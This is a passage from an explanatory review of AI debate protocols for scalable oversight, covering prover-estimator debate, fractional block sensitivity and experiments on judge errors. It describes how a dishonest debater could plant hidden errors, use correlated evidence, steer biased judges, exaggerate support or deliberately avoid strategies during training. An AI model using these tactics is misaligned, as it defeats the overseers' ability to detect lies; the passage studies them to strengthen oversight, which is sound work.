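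Mathematical proofs usually can't be strengthened in this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use probabilities for the rest. This would work well if most questions divide cleanly into exact reasoning and weighing evidence, which they call an optimistic hope.

### Barnes's objection

Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She praised the mathematics but did not think the result should much change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem for recursive debate. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading, though it is unchanged in the July 2026 revision.

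Barnes objected that a judge can achieve soundness simply by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is doing so without also rejecting honest arguments that are long and delicate, and she argued that the new protocol rejects them. She concluded that it does not solve the examples in the 2020 post.

She also read the stability condition in the first version as excluding any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. Under the revised definition, such an argument has a value of ρ equal to the number of steps it needs at each level, so the rules can accommodate it if the designers set ρ that high. Her point still holds in practice, because the reward then becomes as rare as finding an error by chance.

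Irving agreed with her comment, and his reply was mostly about evidence. He said later debate experiments had been too weak to detect obfuscation, so he wanted more experiments with people and datasets built to provoke it. The post itself acknowledges that the paper does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments.

Jacob Pfau, a researcher at UK AISI, disagreed more. He argued that people who had thought obfuscation threatened soundness should change their minds considerably on learning that it threatens only completeness. He asked whether Barnes's real worry was that the proof of a good estimator's existence is too weak to matter in practice. Barnes replied that she had always regarded obfuscation as a completeness problem. The two positions are compatible, since a developer who mainly fears being deceived gains something from the protocol, while one who needs answers to hard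 questions may gain very little.

Barnes sees two ways the problem might be manageable. First, it may be rare, because dishonest debaters might find it hard to obfuscate most subjects, or honest ones might usually be able to find a short, stable argument. She thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her own experiments had relied too little on independent lines of evidence. Second, a protocol might be able to recognize when the debaters would know where to look for a flaw if there was one, which would let the judge trust some long and fragile arguments. Debaters would know where to look in the proof of the quick primality test, but not in the claims about ranges of factors.

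Pfau proposed a dataset to find out how often stable arguments exist. The debaters see a textbook's proof of one theorem, which the judge cannot see, and argue about whether the proof uses another theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose. Pfau could not say what independent evidence for such a judgment would look like.

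### Evidence that only looks independent

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer one general way to make a fragile argument stable, which is to support each basic claim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. If each piece is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time with three pieces and 0.03% with eleven. The pieces have to fail independently, but the debate does not check that they do. The lack of a check matters for safety as well as usefulness, because a dishonest prover could present evidence that all depends on one hidden assumption.

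The forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* calculates how much harm correlated errors can do. Suppose all the pieces of evidence share a blind spot that makes them fail together 10% of the time. Each piece checked separately is wrong 10% of the time, as in the honest case, but the majority is also wrong 10% of the time, however many pieces there are. Even with a much weaker correlation of 0.01 between the errors of any two pieces, a billion pieces carry no more information than about 100 independent ones.

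The post's author, a 14-year-old studying the subject independently, says that no specialist had checked the work. But the calculations are standard and address a gap that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had identified. The author suggests estimating the correlation from a prover's past debates and refusing to trust the vote if the correlation is too high. A prover could still behave well only until the judge trusted its record.

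The completeness theorem has a second condition, which is that the prover must know the answers to the subclaims. This rules out a mathematical shortcut. Irving pointed out that one can rewrite almost any problem so that its answer has a great many independent supports, by extending it to a larger algebraic system, but the debaters could not then answer the new subclaims.

### When the prover knows more, or the judge is biased

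A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. In the ten-part example, the prover could plant an error, pursue the false subclaim, bet that the estimator's 90% is too high, and win 0.9 every time. This would expose the prover's own argument as false, but the last round is worth far more than the initial reward for a correct answer.

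Irving replied that the two debaters are supposed to have the same knowledge, for example because they are copies of one model. He thinks the prover should be unable to hide anything from the estimator if the estimator can also see the prover's reasoning or context. He accepted that this fails if the prover is a stronger or very different model. Training can create such a difference, since the two debaters practice different tasks.

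Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, raised the problem of biased judges, such as people who tend to disbelieve claims with a negative tone. The prover writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue, so it can steer the debate toward one the judge will get wrong. An estimator that gives the true probability then loses the last bet. If it predicts the judge's mistake instead, its estimate for the subclaim may contradict its estimate for the main claim, and the prover can profit from that. Small mistakes matter because the stakes are uneven. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a prover that finds a subclaim where the judge's average verdict differs from the estimate by one percentage point earns 0.01, about two and a half times the reward for a correct answer.

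Irving called this "a big issue." In his view, debate is a shortcut for an enormous evaluation in which people would judge every branch of the argument. If people are systematically wrong, the full evaluation may be wrong too, and debate will be no better. Some protocols might still tolerate particular kinds of error.

### What a safety case would need

UK AISI's researchers had this protocol in mind when they wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out how an AI company might argue that a research agent is safe to use internally. They imagine the agent doing tasks that would take a person about one to three weeks. The protocol is supposed to ensure that the agent gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time once training has reached equilibrium.

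The sketch calls for evidence of stability but provides none. It argues that this gap threatens usefulness more than safety, because the protocol would return no answer to a question without a stable argument. The 2026 theorems do not quite guarantee this behavior, because they concern average earnings over a collection of questions. A developer could therefore learn from low earnings that training had failed, but not which answers to discard.

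The sketch also acknowledges that this protocol, unlike cross-examination, does not stop a prover from shifting the meaning of a word between subclaims. The protocol uses a copy of the prover with no memory of the debate only in the last round, where the copy supplies the evidence that the judge examines. This keeps the evidence consistent but does not settle what the words in the earlier subclaims mean.

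Training might also fail to reach the equilibrium. Efficient methods exist for small games of this type whose strategies can all be listed in a table, but nobody can list the strategies of a language model. A model might deliberately avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. The sketch proposes a partial test in which developers freeze the prover and continue training the estimator. If the prover's reward then drops substantially, the estimator had been missing good replies, and the earlier result was not an equilibrium.

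### The first training experiment

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models with this protocol. They used separate copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, as prover and estimator. The questions came from QuALITY, the multiple-choice reading test used in earlier debate experiments, whose passages often run to several thousand words. Each debate began with the claim that a certain answer was correct. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced the human judge, with a majority vote over several checks.

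Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question. The estimator was updated every iteration to reduce its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the judge's labels. The prover was updated every fifth iteration, at most twenty times.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving, though it avoided some of the worst values seen without training. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its outputs stayed close to the original model's. Guan and Hou say that a prover frozen from the start would probably have behaved about the same.

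Larger models did not solve the problem. With three- and eight-billion-parameter Llama models, the estimator's score still fluctuated heavily and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The largest run took four days for 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim did not properly represent the main claim, and the next had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, although it was given the passage.

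The experiment differed from the theory in most of the ways that matter.

| In the theory | In the experiment |
|---|---|
| The estimator loses what the prover earns | The estimator learned to match the judge's labels |
| The estimator gives a joint distribution | The estimator gave a separate probability for each subclaim |
| The prover earns by exposing errors and inconsistencies, for growing stakes | The prover's reward came from the judge's labels and also favored correct final answers |
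| The prover knows the answers to its subclaims | The prover often could not write coherent subclaims |
| Small errors in subclaims have limited effects | Subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support |
| The estimator responds almost perfectly to the prover | The estimator did not reliably improve |
| The judge's verdicts are correct | The judge's labels were noisy |

Separate probabilities alone would undermine the argument in the ten-part example, because ten independent probabilities of 90% imply a 35% chance that the whole argument is right.

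Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and say that scale alone does not explain it. Their evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. No run met the theory's conditions, and they list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among their limitations. They also say that the agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with a prover that barely changed and mostly lost. They planned comparisons with ordinary debate and with a model answering alone, but the published results compare the trained models only with untrained ones and omit accuracy on the final answers.

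The experiment shows that the protocol requires skills that small models lack. The prover must be able to divide a claim sensibly, and the estimator must give better than arbitrary probabilities, before either can learn from the bets. The experiment does not test whether the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments, because the debates were too shallow and Guan and Hou did not build any arguments with hidden flaws.

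Their plan for further work addresses these problems one at a time. They would start with subclaims that a program can check, such as whether a quotation appears in the passage, and measure how coherent the prover's subclaims are before any training. They would then train the estimator alone until its probabilities were reliable, train a prover against a frozen copy of it, and finally train both together. They would introduce deep arguments with hidden errors only after that worked.

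## Letting the critic object that an argument is too fragile

Prover-estimator debate needs an estimator that states sensible probabilities, and the one Guan and Hou trained never learned to do this reliably. In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol in which the critic calculates the probabilities it needs. Three of these four researchers also found and corrected the error in the 2025 theorem about prover-estimator debate. The 2026 protocol covers the same class of arguments as prover-estimator debate, but it also lets the critic end the debate by showing that a conclusion depends too delicately on its subclaims.

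### The rules

In Li and colleagues' example of the published papers, the proponent is an AI agent doing a social science research project, and it claims that a certain statistical assumption is justified. Each subclaim is that one paper is correct and supports the assumption, and the rule agreed beforehand for combining the answers is a majority vote. The designers also choose the number of levels *d* and a limit ρ on fragility.

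1. The proponent states whether the main claim is true.
2. It divides the claim into *q* subclaims and answers "true" or "false" to each. If the agreed rule, applied to these answers, contradicts what the proponent said about the claim, the proponent loses.
3. The critic calculates how delicately the conclusion depends on the answers. If the result is above ρ, the proponent loses.
4. Otherwise, the critic calculates a weight for each subclaim and draws one at random in proportion to the weights. The debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim.
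5. After *d* levels, a human judges the remaining subclaim. The proponent wins if the human agrees with its answer, and the critic wins if not.

### How to measure fragility

Step 3 uses a quantity called *fractional block sensitivity*. A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims that would reverse the conclusion if all their answers were reversed together. An argument is fragile if it has many sensitive blocks that overlap little, because a dishonest proponent could then have put its errors in any of them.

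Suppose a claim is true if the data are authentic and at least two of four analyses support it. The proponent answers "true" to all five subclaims. The subclaim about the data is a sensitive block by itself. The subclaims about any three analyses also form one, because reversing them leaves only one analysis in support. Every other sensitive block contains one of these.

To measure the fragility, give each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*(*B*) of zero or more. The blocks that contain any given subclaim may have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total that all the blocks can have:

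maximize Σ *w*(*B*) over all sensitive blocks *B*,

subject to Σ *w*(*B*) ≤ 1 over the blocks containing *i*, for every subclaim *i*.

In the example, the data block gets a weight of 1. The four possible blocks of three analyses get 1/3 each, because each analysis belongs to three of them. The total weight is 1 + 4/3, or about 2.3.

This kind of problem, a linear program, has a counterpart called its dual, whose optimum is the same number. The dual puts weights on the subclaims instead of the blocks, and makes their total as small as possible:

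minimize Σ *t*(*i*) over all subclaims *i*, with every *t*(*i*) ≥ 0,

subject to Σ *t*(*i*) ≥ 1 over the subclaims in *B*, for every sensitive block *B*.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first problem as packing blocks and the second as hitting them. The critic uses the hitting problem, and divides each subclaim's weight by the total weight to get the probability of drawing that subclaim.

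| Subclaim | Weight *t*(*i*) | Probability of drawing it |
|---|---|---|
| The data are authentic | 1 | 3/7 (43%) |
| Each of the four analyses | 1/3 | 1/7 (14%) |

If only the data are fake, the critic has a 43% chance of finding out, compared with 20% if it drew all five subclaims with equal probability. If three analyses are wrong, it also has a 43% chance of drawing one of them.

The measure predates its use in debate. Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, credit it to two groups working independently that year. Suppose someone receives a list of answers and must reject it at least half the time if the correct answers would lead to a different conclusion. The measure equals, up to a constant factor, the number of checks they need. The critic has essentially the same task.

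### A majority of 99 studies

Suppose there are 99 studies, and the proponent says that 66 of them support its claim. The claim needs at least 50 to be true. If it is false, the proponent must have wrongly counted at least 17 of the 66, since 66 − 17 = 49. By symmetry, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, and the other 33 get zero. The weights total 66/17, or about 3.9. A study drawn at random from the 66 has a probability of at least 17/66, or about one in four, of being one the proponent counted wrongly.

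| Studies said to support the claim | False ones needed to overturn it | Fractional block sensitivity | Chance that one draw finds a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |

With ρ set to 4, 66 is the smallest number that passes. At 65, the figure is 65/16, or about 4.06, and the proponent loses immediately.

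The studies don't have to fail independently. If 17 of them used the same faulty instrument, the critic is just as likely to draw one of them as if the 17 had failed for unrelated reasons. But the protocol cannot handle a flaw that a person looking at one study would miss.

Symmetry makes this calculation easy for a majority vote, but 99 subclaims have about 6 × 10²⁹ possible blocks, so the critic could not list them all for an arbitrary rule. The protocol therefore needs rules simple enough that the critic can do the calculation without listing every block.

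### A chain of deductions

A chain of ten deductions has a ρ of 10, like the earlier argument with ten necessary subclaims, because each deduction is a sensitive block by itself and the blocks don't overlap. With a limit of 4, the critic ends the debate. With a limit of 10, the argument passes, but if just one step is false, the critic has a one in ten chance of drawing it.

A proponent can get a longer chain past the limit by splitting it in half, then splitting the chosen half again, and so on, because the figure is then only 2 at each level. A chain of 1,024 steps takes ten levels, and random draws find a single false step in it once in 1,024 debates on average. The limit on depth prevents this. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a chain can have at most 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 steps.

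The same two limits stop the dishonest argument that RSA-2048 has no factors. After three rounds of splitting each range into four, every range still contains more than 10³⁰⁰ numbers. A judge who can't check a range that large should refuse to accept that it contains no factor.

Disputing a chain is much easier than defending one. If a contract is valid only when it meets ten conditions, a proponent who says it is valid needs all ten to hold, so the figure is 10. A proponent who says it is invalid because it fails the fourth condition needs only that answer to be right, so the figure is 1 and the critic will always draw the fourth condition.

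### Why the critic catches a false claim

The proof is short. Suppose that the proponent's answer to the current claim is wrong.

1. At least one of its answers to the subclaims must also be wrong. If all were correct, the agreed rule would give the correct answer to the claim, contradicting the proponent, and it would lose in step 2 of the debate.
2. Correcting exactly the wrong answers would reverse the conclusion, so the wrong answers form a sensitive block.
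3. The weights in any sensitive block add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ. The critic therefore draws a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ.
4. The next level then begins with a wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies.

After *d* levels, the proponent has lost or is defending a wrong answer in front of the human with probability at least

(1/ρ)ᵈ = ρ^(−*d*).

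The third point holds whatever happened at earlier levels, so the proponent gains nothing by adapting its subclaims to the critic's earlier draws.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, the critic has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a false claim in each debate. To be 99% certain of catching it at least once, a developer needs 293 debates, because the chance of missing it in all of them is at most (63/64)²⁹³, which is just under 1%. A full search with 99 subclaims per level would cover 99³ = 970,299 endpoints.

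Each debate needs one human verdict, so certainty about a single question needs 293 verdicts. Li and colleagues note that writing out the whole argument beforehand, as in doubly-efficient debate, would reduce this to one. But the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 endpoints, whereas in this protocol the proponent answers only 297 subclaims per debate.

### Guarantees for every question

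Brown-Cohen and colleagues show in their July 2026 revision that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ. The two protocols therefore accept the same arguments, and both require an honest proponent to know the answers to its subclaims. They differ in how they affect participants other than the honest proponent.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' protocol |
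|---|---|---|
| Critic's task | State a probability for every combination of subclaims | Calculate the fragility and draw a subclaim |
| Who picks the next subclaim | The proponent | The critic |
| Guarantee against false claims | On average over a collection of questions | On each question |
| Critic's best strategy | Depends on the proponent | The same against every proponent |
| Fragile arguments | Earn too little on average | Lose at once, for a stated reason |

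An average over a thousand questions barely changes if the proponent lies about only one of them, such as whether its code contains a back door. In the new protocol, the critic has the same minimum chance of catching that lie as any other. Developers can also see which answers failed because the argument was too fragile and which failed because a subclaim was false.

Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. This is slightly too strong for the critic, because a critic that knows where the error is does better to go straight there than to draw at random. The theorem guarantees the critic a minimum chance of success that no proponent can reduce.

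The claim holds for the proponent only if it has a stable argument. Suppose 55 of the 99 studies really support a true claim. An honest proponent reports 55 and loses, because 9.2 is above the limit of 4. A proponent that falsely counts 11 more studies, for a total of 66, loses a one-level debate only if the critic draws one of those 11, which happens one time in six. Over 17 debates, the number needed for 99% certainty at one level, the critic would expose the exaggeration about 95% of the time. But training rewards each debate separately, so a proponent in this position would learn to exaggerate.

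The guarantee that an honest proponent always wins also assumes that neither the proponent nor the human makes mistakes. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a liar who hides its errors perfectly loses only 1.6% of debates. An honest proponent that gets 2% of the lowest subclaims wrong loses about 2%, which is more than the liar. If the human wrongly rejects 1% of true subclaims, an honest proponent has only a 5% chance of winning all 293 debates. A developer therefore could not reject an answer after a single loss, and would have to compare how often different answers lose.

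### Why other protocols cannot do much better

A one in 64 chance may look poor, but Li and colleagues prove that it is close to the best possible for an argument this fragile. They imagine that the judge and an honest critic work together, see the whole tree of subclaims and may ask the proponent anything. The one restriction is that they can learn the truth about an endpoint only by asking for a human verdict on it. If the fractional block sensitivity is at least ρ at every claim in the tree, they need at least

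(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

verdicts to judge both true and false claims correctly with probability 1 − ε. With ρ = 4, three levels and an error rate of 1%, this comes to 63 verdicts, about a fifth of the 293 that the protocol uses.

In the proof, a liar hides its errors by treating the weights on blocks as probabilities and picking one block at random to be false. In the example of the studies, it picks 17 of the 66 at random to be false. A checker who can check only one study then has a 26% chance of finding a false one, whichever study it checks. When one claim rests on others, the liar can do the same at every level, and the chances multiply. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013) had already shown, without reference to debate, that the measure multiplies in this way under fairly general conditions.

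The bound counts the verdicts the critic works out for itself as well as those the judge asks for, so it does not contradict the result for doubly-efficient debate, where the critic has to go through the whole argument first. The bound assumes that every endpoint involves a different question, since otherwise one verdict could settle many endpoints.

Human judgments follow patterns, so the assumption most open to challenge is that human judgment is a black box, which a protocol can query but not analyze. For example, someone who rejects one study because of a faulty instrument will probably reject the others that used it, and a checker who knew this could skip several questions.

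Chen and colleagues show that one query is enough to verify a whole computation in an extreme case of such structure, where the answers come from a low-degree polynomial (a formula that uses only addition and multiplication, with small powers). This holds against any dishonest proponent with polynomial computing power, and it needs no critic. A database can be converted into such a polynomial, but nobody knows how to do the same for human judgment. Li and colleagues think it implausible that such methods will carry over, because they would require something like access to the code behind a person's verdicts. Li and colleagues leave open whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

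### What becomes of unfocused doubt

An honest critic who believes a conclusion is false but can't say where the argument fails can now draw a subclaim at random. The judge then doesn't have to decide how seriously to take the critic's doubt. The critic needs to understand how the subclaims combine, but doesn't need to know which are true.

A dishonest critic gains nothing from the same move if the proponent has a stable argument and has answered every subclaim correctly. It may ignore the weights and choose any subclaim, but it can win only if the human gives the wrong verdict.

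A critic who objects that an argument is too fragile also names no faulty step, but can prove the objection by presenting weights on sensitive blocks that add up to more than ρ. If the proponent says that 50 of 99 studies support its claim, the critic can point out that any one of the 50 could overturn the conclusion by itself, which gives 50 separate blocks. If the argument is stable, no such weights exist, and the proponent can prove this by presenting weights on the subclaims that add up to ρ or less and give every sensitive block at least 1. Repeating or rewording the objection doesn't change these sums, so flooding doesn't help the critic either.

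A program with a source of random numbers could play this critic. That makes the critic hard to corrupt, but the protocol also makes no use of the abilities of a critic as capable as the proponent. Li and colleagues ask whether a protocol that did use them could get past their bound, perhaps by exploiting the proponent's limited computing power.

General doubt can still arise over whether the subclaims settle the claim. A majority of 99 studies is meaningful only if the list covers the relevant literature. A dishonest proponent could leave out a hundred unfavorable papers and answer truthfully about the rest, and checking studies drawn from its list would never expose the omission. In the theory, the agreed rule rejects any set of subclaims that does not settle the claim, and people can easily verify that it does so. Ought's judges often failed to notice missing evidence, which suggests that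 this will be difficult in practice.

### True claims that lose

With a limit of 4, a claim supported by 60 of 99 studies is true under the majority rule but loses the debate. Li and colleagues consider this result natural when the subclaims depend on imprecise human judgments, because a conclusion that a few wrong subclaims could overturn deserves suspicion. They are probably right about such arguments. If each of ten necessary steps independently has a 95% chance of being correct, all ten hold only 60% of the time, even if nobody lies.

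The case is weaker for exact reasoning. If each of the ten steps has a 99.99% chance of being correct, all ten are correct 99.9% of the time. But the fractional block sensitivity is 10 for both arguments, because it depends only on how the steps combine, not on how reliable they are. It would help to have a proof checker such as Lean verify the exact parts, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest for mathematical subclaims. A chain of a hundred verified steps could then count as a single subclaim.

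Developers can allow more fragile arguments by running more debates. Raising ρ from 4 to 10 at three levels increases the number needed for 99% certainty from 293 to 4,603. In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about prover-estimator debate, Barnes observed that stability and compactness "trade off against each other." In her view, the important factor is how quickly exploring the argument yields evidence about which debater is dishonest. The quantity ρᵈ measures this directly. A chain of 1,024 steps requires the same number of debates whether the proponent presents all the steps at once (ρ = 1,024, one level) or halves the chain ten times (ρ = 2, ten levels).

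Some knowledge may not fit into an argument of practical size, however the argument is structured. Barnes's example is the model that learned to translate without seeing any translations. It might be able to translate a sentence correctly but not to give a compact, stable argument for the translation. She thought such cases might be relatively rare, but nobody has measured how common they are.

### The lack of experiments

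Li and colleagues report no experiment, and a limited search found no test of their protocol by anyone else. The closest work it found is Guan and Hou's attempt to train small models on prover-estimator debate. The protocol from Li and colleagues would avoid one of the problems Guan and Hou had, because the critic's probabilities come from a calculation. It would not help with their prover's incoherent subclaims, since no agreed rule could derive a claim from them.

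Guan and Hou suggest restricting subclaims to a few types, such as a quotation offered as evidence or a contradiction between two statements, each with required fields. This would suit the new protocol, which requires subclaims to fit a rule chosen in advance.

A useful first experiment would require no training. Researchers could ask a strong model to break questions with known answers into subclaims, check whether the subclaims settle each question, and calculate the fractional block sensitivity of the arguments that pass. The results would show how many correct answers a limit of 4 would reject, and whether models can find sturdier arguments when they know fragile ones lose.

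## Which errors judges make under different debate rules

Researchers can test some debate rules without training models to exploit them. They have existing models argue about questions with known answers, show the transcripts to a weaker judge, and count the judge's mistakes. A rule that makes judges more suspicious will reduce false acceptances but may add as many false rejections, so researchers should count the two separately.

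### A critic that may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, contains the most detailed count of judges' errors. A strong model writes a solution and a copy of it acts as critic. The critic decides whether it agrees and gives its reasons, then both sides argue for two rounds. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the model that wrote the solution defends it alone. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. A related post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added competition mathematics.

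Elasky and colleagues score "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts separately because accuracy alone would overrate a judge who approves everything. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, that judge is right 60.8% of the time without catching any errors. Each score, called F1, combines how often verdicts of that kind are right with the share of relevant cases the judge finds. The average of the two scores is the *macro-F1*. The judge who approves everything gets 0.756 for "correct" verdicts and zero for "incorrect" ones, so the macro-F1 is 0.378.

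| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Solution and self-defense | Solution and first critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
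| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Full debate scored higher than self-defense in seven of the eight rows, though the researchers count only five of these as real improvements. Part of that advantage arises because one-sided advocacy harms the judge's accuracy. With gpt-oss on mathematics, debate scored 0.746 and self-defense scored 0.682, but a judge who saw only the solution scored 0.750. The rebuttals changed the scores little, as the last two columns show.

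On the three pairings that benefited in the original paper, wrong approvals fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while wrong rejections stayed roughly level. These figures appear to be shares of all verdicts, which understates the improvement on incorrect solutions. The post allows a rough calculation. With Gemini, debate raised accuracy by 10.8 points, and raised the average of the judge's success rates on correct and incorrect solutions by 14.0 points. Suppose that 62.5% of the solutions were correct, which is how often Gemini solves these puzzles alone. If *a* is the gain on correct solutions and *b* the gain on incorrect ones, then

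0.625*a* + 0.375*b* = 10.8 and (*a* + *b*)/2 = 14.0,

so *a* is about 1 and *b* about 27. The judge caught roughly 27 more of every hundred incorrect solutions and rejected no more of the correct ones. The same calculation for the larger Qwen pair on programming gives about 0 and 28. Here, at least, fewer false acceptances did not cost more false rejections.

### When the judge follows the critic

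According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic that knows more than the judge helps only if the judge also checks what the critic says. They measured this checking as the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked anything out for itself. In full debates, the share was at least 91% for the judges in the three successful pairings. For the gpt-oss judge, it was 82% under consultancy but only 31% in debate, where the judge mostly summarized what each side had said.

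The post describes this as a threshold of ability that varies by subject, but gives no number for it. The model gpt-oss-20B fell below the threshold in programming but not in mathematics. Weaker judges that did try to check often made basic arithmetic mistakes. The researchers treat the pattern as a hypothesis because they had so few pairings, and they could not fully separate it from general differences in ability.

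Even the successful judges may have relied heavily on the critic. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it got right, was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. The post concludes that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping," though harder questions may explain part of the drop.

These critics could agree without penalty, and when they erred, they mostly approved incorrect solutions. A judge who followed them would reject few correct solutions. The critic that Wells and colleagues trained called every solution wrong, so a judge who followed it would reject correct solutions too. The result may therefore not carry over to critics of that kind.

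Julian Michael, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, raised a related objection in the comments. The set-up sounded to him more like a grader with assistance than the adversarial debate he thinks researchers need to test. He also worried that macro-F1 favors debate because it rewards judges who give a balanced mix of verdicts. Elasky accepted that the format was not adversarial, but answered the worry about macro-F1 with a calculation for the larger Qwen pair on programming. If judges guessed at random but approved as often as the real ones did, their macro-F1 would differ by about one point between the two formats. The measured gap was 14 points, or about 7 with a simpler prompt.

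### How people and AI judges change their minds

Most other experiments ask the judge to choose between two answers. Every false acceptance is then also a false rejection, because accepting the wrong answer means rejecting the right one. These experiments cannot show one error rate falling while the other rises, but they can show whether a debate corrects judges who were initially wrong or misleads judges who were initially right.

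*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* measures both. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical topics. In one pair, the first statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second is that it merely funded research into them and gave up. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. The five human experiments had 507 participants in total, who each judged one dispute.

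The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of people in the two basic conditions.

| | Two debaters (92 people) | One adviser (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 38 | 41 |
| Of these, switched to the wrong answer | 4 (11%) | 18 (44%) |
| Wrong beforehand | 54 | 39 |
| Of these, switched to the right answer | 19 (35%) | 16 (41%) |
| Right afterwards | 53 (58%) | 39 (49%) |

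A single adviser corrected judges' mistakes about as often as a debate did, but talked judges out of correct answers four times as often. The second debater therefore mainly protected judges who were already right. With a single adviser, judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, but their accuracy didn't improve. After a debate, confidence rose from 58 to 68, and accuracy rose too.

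The effect was still modest. Participants first said what they believed about the topic as a whole, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and then chose between the two statements. Among those who started with the wrong general belief, accuracy more than doubled but reached only 44%.

The AI judges gave no such consistent result. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about as accurate as a coin toss. The researchers also instructed some AI judges to hold a true or false general belief. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further toward the belief it was given, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a false belief, improved from 3.5% to 20.2%.

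The researchers suggest that the models already knew many of the facts, so they had little to learn from a debate and more chances to be misled. People started near chance and had more to learn. The people also held their own prior beliefs, while the models were partly following instructions, so the comparison does not prove that people are better judges in general.

Combining judges helped people more than it helped models. The researchers afterward sorted participants into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. No voting rule significantly improved the AI groups, probably because copies of one model make the same mistakes, but discussion helped groups of seven AI judges when the judges were different models.

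### Experts who may change sides

The critic in Elasky's experiments could agree at the start but could not switch later. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, go further and remove the contest altogether. Two expert models that have given different answers work as follows:

1. Each reads the other's latest argument and identifies the *crux*, the premise or step on which they differ.
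2. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
3. They stop when they agree, or after five turns.
4. The judge reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

In the debate condition, both experts had to defend their first answer to the end. The 620 test questions came from three sets of very hard multiple-choice problems, and the analysis covers those where exactly one expert's first answer was right. The judges were two weak models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

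| Accuracy (%) | Judge alone | Two separate advisers | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Better expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 | 64.4 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 | 64.9 |
| Average | 19.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points on average, and did better in ten of the twelve combinations of judge, experts and question set. But a judge who chose between the experts' answers by tossing a coin would be right 50% of the time, so these judges got nothing useful from the debates. With the first pair of experts, even two advisers who never spoke to each other did better than disagreement resolution. With stronger judges, debate did better by about three points.

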